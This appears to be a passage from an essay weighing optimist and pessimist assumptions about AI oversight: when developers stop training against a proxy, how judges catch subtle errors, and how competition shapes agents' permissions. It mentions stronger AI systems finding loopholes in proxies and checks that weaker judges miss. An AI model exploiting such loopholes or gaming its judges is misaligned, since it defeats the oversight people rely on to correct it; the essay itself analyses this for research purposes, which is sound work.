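The two sides' assumptions differ in how much control developers have over the quantity held fixed. Developers choose when to stop training, how often to replace a proxy, how much to spend on checks and which permissions to grant. A pessimist who holds these constant is predicting what developers will choose, and developers can make that prediction false by choosing differently.

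Nobody can choose whether people will recognise a subtle error in a stronger system's work, or whether a more powerful search will miss a loophole. Unaided human judgement has no obvious reason to improve just because AI does, so Leike's level line is a more reasonable assumption than a fixed training length. Optimists who expect AI assistance to raise the line need evidence, such as the debate experiments. Anyone who expects a stronger system to find no more loopholes than a weaker one also needs evidence, because search can improve without developers doing anything.

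The quantities developers control still depend partly on quantities they don't. For example, developers can choose when to stop training, but to stop at the peak they need a judge who can tell when the work has started to get worse.

Competition may also limit what developers are willing to do. A company gets a better product by stopping at the true peak, which gives it a commercial reason to stop there if customers can tell the difference, but it may profit by training for longer if customers like the same superficial features that the proxy rewards. Better judging also costs more. The stronger judge in Yang's experiments cost 20 times as much as the one used for training, and Mahmoud and colleagues say weak judges remain common partly because of cost.

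Permissions are harder to limit, because a company that restricts its agents may lose customers to a rival whose agents can do more. Anthropic's decision to delay its next models by two months suggests that a leading company will sometimes accept such a loss, but Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down unilaterally suggests that this willingness has limits. A pessimist who expects competition to widen permissions no longer assumes they are fixed, but must show that companies will keep granting access even after it has caused harm.
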